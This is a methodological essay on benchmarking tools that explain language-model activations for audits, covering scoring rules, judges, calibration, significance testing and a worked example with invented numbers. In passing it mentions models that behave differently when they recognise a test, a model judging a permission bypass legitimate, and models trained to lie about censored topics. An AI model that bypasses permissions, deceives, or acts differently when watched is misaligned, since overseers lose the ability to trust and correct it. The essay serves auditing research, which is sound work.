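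Every cause in CHIVE is something that researchers can change by editing a prompt. Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, discusses this in a commentary on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He calls the test fair, and it lowered his opinion of the tools, but he expects them to be most valuable where behaviour alone can't settle the question. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone because it has recognised that it is being tested. To check this by editing the prompt, researchers would have to build a convincing scenario in which the model could kill a person, which is very hard.

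Marks also gives a reason to think that the tools could have helped here. In one case, Qwen3 8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing the programme's popularity in its written reasoning. But the programme was first in the list, and moving it to the end reduced the count to 4 out of 30. An explanation could have identified its position in the list as unusually prominent. A commenter replied that some of these behaviours may be simple habits from the training data, with little processing for a tool to detect. The model may just have learned that the best-known item tends to come first.

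The result matters for real audits because statements about a model's beliefs often imply causal claims. In their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. The report is reassuring only if the model would have respected those permissions had it not considered the bypass legitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" unless an experiment supports them. They note that most of the case studies published with new models don't include a comparison with someone who has read only the transcript. Adding one would take little effort and would show which findings an auditor could have made without the explanations.

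## Scoring the answers, with a worked example

Comparing an explainer with a control produces two scores. The scoring rules can create or hide a difference between them, and a real difference may be too small to confirm with the number of questions asked.

### Attempts, length limits and matching words

Li and colleagues counted Patchscopes as correct if any of its 32 attempts was correct. Under that rule, independent blind guesses among ten answers would succeed about 97% of the time. Even five guesses would succeed 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a single guess. The rule creates a false advantage for the explainer if only the explainer gets the extra attempts. If every method gets 32, the rule can hide a real advantage, because a perfect explainer could beat blind guessing by only three points. It is safer to allow one answer per question. If auditors would look at several outputs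 in practice, the reader can do the same before committing to one answer.

The 20-token limit in the same study had the opposite problem, since it penalised the wordy text-only baseline. Raising the limit helps, but a longer output is also more likely to mention the right word by accident. Another solution is to extract a short answer from each output before scoring it. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle tended to answer in full sentences when it had to report an encoded instruction, so they used GPT-4.1 to extract the instruction from each answer. In a comparison, the baseline's answers need the same extraction.

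Searching an answer for the right word can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Li and colleagues found a Patchscopes score slightly above zero on the fantasy version of PersonaQA, but only because the answer appeared inside a longer word, as "Oman" does in "woman". A simple search for "Norway" would also accept "She is not from Norway". It would reject "hockey" when the listed answer is "ice hockey", so Karvonen and colleagues listed acceptable alternatives for about ten attributes. Benchmark builders should match whole words, fix the alternatives in advance, and read some of the accepted and rejected answers.

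A grading scale can also have top scores that no method can reach. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on six models trained to give bad advice, using a scale from 1 to 5. An auditor scored 2 for identifying the subject of the training, such as finance. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model, but only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its subject. The oracle and an earlier method both averaged about 2. This tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because both had almost no room to score higher.

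### When the answer is always "No"

Suppose an explainer gives "Yes" probabilities of 30% and 25% in two cases where "Yes" is correct, and 10% and 5% in two cases where "No" is correct. All four are below 50%, so it answers "No" every time and its accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin flip. But its probabilities separate the two kinds of case perfectly. AUC measures this separation as the chance that a random "Yes" case gets a higher probability of "Yes" than a random "No" case, which here is 100%.

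This explains the gap between accuracy (0.50) and AUC (0.83) that Bauer and colleagues found when they asked an oracle whether a response was sycophantic (meant to please the user). In the forum version of their paper, they add that changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" can easily move accuracy by 20 percentage points. The new wording makes "Yes" more or less likely in every case, which changes how many cases cross the threshold but has little effect on their order. They therefore recommend AUC for yes-or-no questions.

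Accuracy is still worth reporting alongside AUC, as Karvonen and colleagues did in the CHIVE test. An auditor who asks one question and gets "No" can't benefit from a high AUC without labelled cases to set the threshold.

Other settings can matter just as much:

- **Wording of open questions.** In Li and colleagues' tests, neutral rewordings lowered Patchscopes' scores by an average of 0.014, about a third as much as LIT's. Adding a wrong suggestion ("I think the official currency is the …, but I'm not sure") lowered LIT's scores further.
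- **Number of activations.** On Bauer and colleagues' backtracking questions, about four fifths of the oracle's gain from reading 50 activations instead of one came from the first 20.
- **Layer.** Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested an oracle for Qwen3.6 27B on Taboo words. Its accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the target and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

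Builders should choose all of these settings on separate questions and then leave them alone.

### Free text or a list of options

Torrielli and colleagues also show how much the results depend on whether the oracle writes its answer or chooses from a list. They tested four oracles on 20 secret words. For each word, they used 100 prompts to the target and three wordings of the question to the oracle, which gave 6,000 answers per oracle. In one condition, the oracle wrote freely. In the other, called forced choice, the researchers calculated the probability the oracle gave to each of the 20 words and took the most probable word as its answer.

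| Target model | Accuracy in free text | Accuracy with forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

Almost none of the wrong free-text answers named another word on the list. Instead, the oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. These generic answers take up probability that would otherwise go to a specific word. On the questions the oracles got wrong in this way, they chose the right word between a third and half of the time under forced choice.

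A failure in free text therefore doesn't show that the explainer found nothing. In the arithmetic test, for example, Jakkli and colleagues' oracle kept answering 10 or 12, but the right number might have ranked high among its other possible answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the forum version of their study, notes this possibility, which they did not check.

A list of options also provides information about the answer. All 20 Taboo targets received the same prompts, so no method could score above 5% without activations, and forced choice did far better than that. In other benchmarks, a reader may be able to rule out implausible options from the text, so the text-only baseline should get the same list. Forced choice is also easier than most audits, because an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list to offer. Reporting both formats shows whether an explainer can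 name the answer unprompted or only recognise it in a list.

### Checking the judge

Open-ended answers usually need a language model as judge, and the judge needs a rule for borderline cases. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched explanations for signs of test awareness, they mainly struggled to separate references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. They counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, since GPQA is a benchmark, but not a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format.

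Their judge agreed with people 97% of the time, but an overall rate can be misleading when one label is rare. If only ten of the 186 explanations they checked referred to a test, a judge that always answered "no" would still agree with people about 95% of the time. Builders should therefore report the judge's agreement separately for the answers that people accept and the answers that people reject.

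Even errors that affect all conditions equally make a real gap look smaller:

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{real gap} \times (a - b)$$

Here $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, a real gap of 6 percentage points shrinks to 4.8. Errors that favour one condition can create a gap where none exists, for instance if the judge is more likely to accept long answers and readers write more when they have an explanation. Hiding the condition from the judge helps, but the length of the answer may still reveal it.

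It can be hard to get a judge to tell good outputs from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric. Bauer and colleagues had this problem when they tried to train oracles on a judge's verdicts.

### Agreement between samples, and confidence

An explainer usually answers whether or not it has found anything, so an auditor needs a way to tell which answers to trust. Bauer and colleagues asked each Taboo question ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions met that threshold.

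Out of 1,000 questions, the filter keeps 194 answers, of which about 183 are right. Without it, the auditor would have about 466 right answers and 534 wrong ones. The filter removes nearly all the errors, but also roughly 280 right answers. It is worth using if a false accusation would do serious harm, but not if the auditor mainly wants ideas to investigate. A benchmark that reports only the 94.3% accuracy on the kept answers makes the explainer look far more capable than it is.

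Agreement also only shows that an explainer is consistent. An oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would pass the filter every time. The controls with swapped and missing activations should therefore go through the same filter.

Torrielli and colleagues studied whether agreement and other signals can serve as a measure of confidence. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, they sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

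$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. A low error isn't enough. An explainer that is right 40% of the time and always reports 40% confidence has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose between answers. The researchers therefore also report an AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

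| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked about confidence | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word in free text | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Share of 20 samples that agree | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the chosen word in forced choice | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

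The confidence score the oracle writes is useless. For Gemma 2 9B it was 100 on essentially every question, and for Qwen3.6 27B it was higher on average when the answer was wrong. But with forced choice, at least 90% of the more confident half of answers were correct for every oracle.

When there is no list of options, agreement between samples is the most reliable sign that an answer is correct. The sampling temperature affects how often samples agree, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature. These results come from a single task and from oracles trained in much the same way. An agreement rate of 80% may correspond to a quite different accuracy when the question is whether a model suspects it is being tested, so a benchmark should measure calibration separately for each kind of question.

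### A benchmark from claim to verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team wants to test whether explanations of a target model's activations help a reader predict the model's next step, and whether that help comes from the activations.

The team writes six tasks with 400 questions each, covering maths, programming and four other subjects. Each question gives the beginning of the target's reasoning and four possible next steps. To find the true answer, the team runs the target 50 times from that point, and keeps the question only if at least 45 runs take the same step. The reader is a language model that chooses one option per question. It does so with four different sets of information, and the team also trains a probe on activations from separate examples. These are the results for the maths task:

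| Condition | Right answers out of 400 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 220 | 55% |
| Text and explanation | 244 | 61% |
| Text and an explanation of another input | 226 | 56.5% |
| Text and an explanation written without an activation | 228 | 57% |
| Probe on the activation | 256 | 64% |

The explanations raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. To judge whether this could be luck, the team compares the reader's two answers to each question:

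| | Right with explanation | Wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with text only** | 182 | 38 |
| **Wrong with text only** | 62 | 118 |

The 300 questions on which the reader was right both times or wrong both times say nothing about which condition is better. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues also used, looks only at the other 100. If the explanations made no difference, gains and losses should be about equally common. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses, the test statistic is

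$$\chi^2 = \frac{(g-l)^2}{g+l} = \frac{(62-38)^2}{62+38} = 5.76$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.6% of the time. An exact calculation gives 0.021. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give a p-value of 0.086, because that ignores that some questions are hard in both conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1 to 11 percentage points.

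The result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if maths were the only task. With six independent tasks and no real effect on any of them, however, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083. The maths result doesn't meet the new threshold. The team could have avoided the correction by naming maths as its main task or planning a single test of all 2,400 questions, but only if it had done so before looking at the results.

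The claim is also that the help comes from the activations, so the reader has to do better with the real explanation than with the swapped one. The reader was right only with the real explanation on 57 questions and only with the swapped one on 39. The statistic is 3.4 and the p-value is 0.066. This test is needed even when the real explanations beat the text-only reader at the 0.05 level and the swapped ones do not, because two results can fall on either side of a threshold without differing much.

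### How many questions would settle it

If gains and losses stayed in the same proportions, the statistic would pass the corrected threshold at about 480 questions. But a new sample won't have exactly the same proportions, and a benchmark of that size would miss a real gain of 6 points about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain, the number of questions has to be about

$$n = \frac{\big(z_\alpha\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

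where $\delta$ is the real gain and $d$ is the share of questions on which the two conditions differ, here 0.25. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 2.64 for 0.0083.

| Real gain | Questions needed for one planned test | Questions needed per task with six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 300 |
| 6 points | 540 | 840 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 3,360 |

With 400 questions, the team had only about a 40% chance of detecting a real gain of 6 points on any one task. Confirming the 4.5-point difference between real and swapped explanations would take about 1,430 questions. The new questions should replace the old ones, because adding questions until the result passes makes a false positive more likely, and the largest gain among the six tasks is probably already partly due to chance.

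Some published comparisons are much too small by this standard. In the forum version of the Jakkli study, the oracle chose the right reason for backtracking on 66% of 15 multiple-choice questions (about ten), and a language model that saw only the probed tokens did so on 47% (about seven). Even if the oracle was right every time the other model was, there would be only three questions that only the oracle got right, which gives an exact p-value of 0.25.

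These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Torrielli and colleagues found that accuracy can differ by a factor of ten from one secret word to another, so 300 questions about the same word provide much less information than 300 questions about different words. They therefore checked their ranking of the methods by resampling whole words as well as single answers. If questions come in groups of size $m$, and the gains within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of questions is

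$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the 400 maths questions came from 20 problems, with 20 questions each and a correlation of 0.1 within each problem, they would provide only as much information as about 138 independent questions. The p-value would then rise from 0.016 to about 0.16.

Rewordings and layers raise the same problem. Li and colleagues mark LIT's score of 0.45 on the food task as significantly worse than the text-only model's 0.58. With 36 questions, the difference is about five answers. If LIT missed five questions that the text-only model got right, and the reverse never happened, the exact p-value would be 0.06, even before any correction. The published test presumably counted the answers from 15 layers as separate evidence, although they concern the same 36 questions.

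The team should conclude that the explanations may help on the maths task, but that the benchmark has not established this. There is even less evidence that any benefit comes from the activations. The explanations could still be useful, since the confidence interval includes gains of up to 11 points.

### Reading the pattern of results

The next table shows what other results would mean, again with invented accuracies in percent. In this example, each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and there are enough questions for a difference of 10 points to be reliable.

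| Text only | With explanation | With swapped explanation | With explanation written without an activation | Probe | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 72 | The explanations help this reader, and the help depends on the right activation |
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | The text is enough, so the questions can't test the explanations |
| 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 72 | The activations predict the answer, but the explanations don't help this reader |
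| 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 25 | Nothing about the explainer: the activations may lack the answer, or the probe may be too weak |
| 55 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 72 | The explanations contain general hints about the task, not information about the particular input |
| 55 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 72 | The help comes from the explainer's own knowledge, the question or simply having more to read |
| 55 | 57 | 40 | 55 | 72 | Wrong explanations mislead the reader, but right ones hardly help |
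| 55 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 25 | The explanations help even though the probe fails, so the probe was too weak |

Even the result in the first row doesn't rule out text inversion. To test for that, the team would need a stronger text-only reader or several targets that process the same text differently.

The control without an activation is easy to run and can overturn the conclusion. Jakkli and colleagues used oracles to question Qwen models that lie about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The oracles gave comparable or better answers without activations, since they were fine-tuned copies of Qwen and already contained the censored facts.

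The row with the misled reader shows why the text-only score matters. Comparing only real and swapped explanations would give a difference of 17 points, although the real explanations raised accuracy by only 2 points over the text-only score.

### What to report

- The claim, the main comparison and the threshold for success, with the date on which the team fixed them
- The target, explainer and reader, along with the layer, the number of activations and the wording of the questions
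- How many settings the team tried, and on which data it chose between them
- The number of attempts, the length limit and the matching rules, for the baselines as well as the explainer
- The score for blind guessing, and both accuracy and AUC for yes-or-no questions
- Scores for every control, including those that gave awkward results
- Questions gained and lost in each comparison, with a confidence interval and the total number of tests
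- The number of independent texts, people or secret words behind the questions
- The judge's agreement with people, separately for accepted and rejected answers
- The share of questions left after any filter, with accuracy before and after
- A random sample of explanations, including failures
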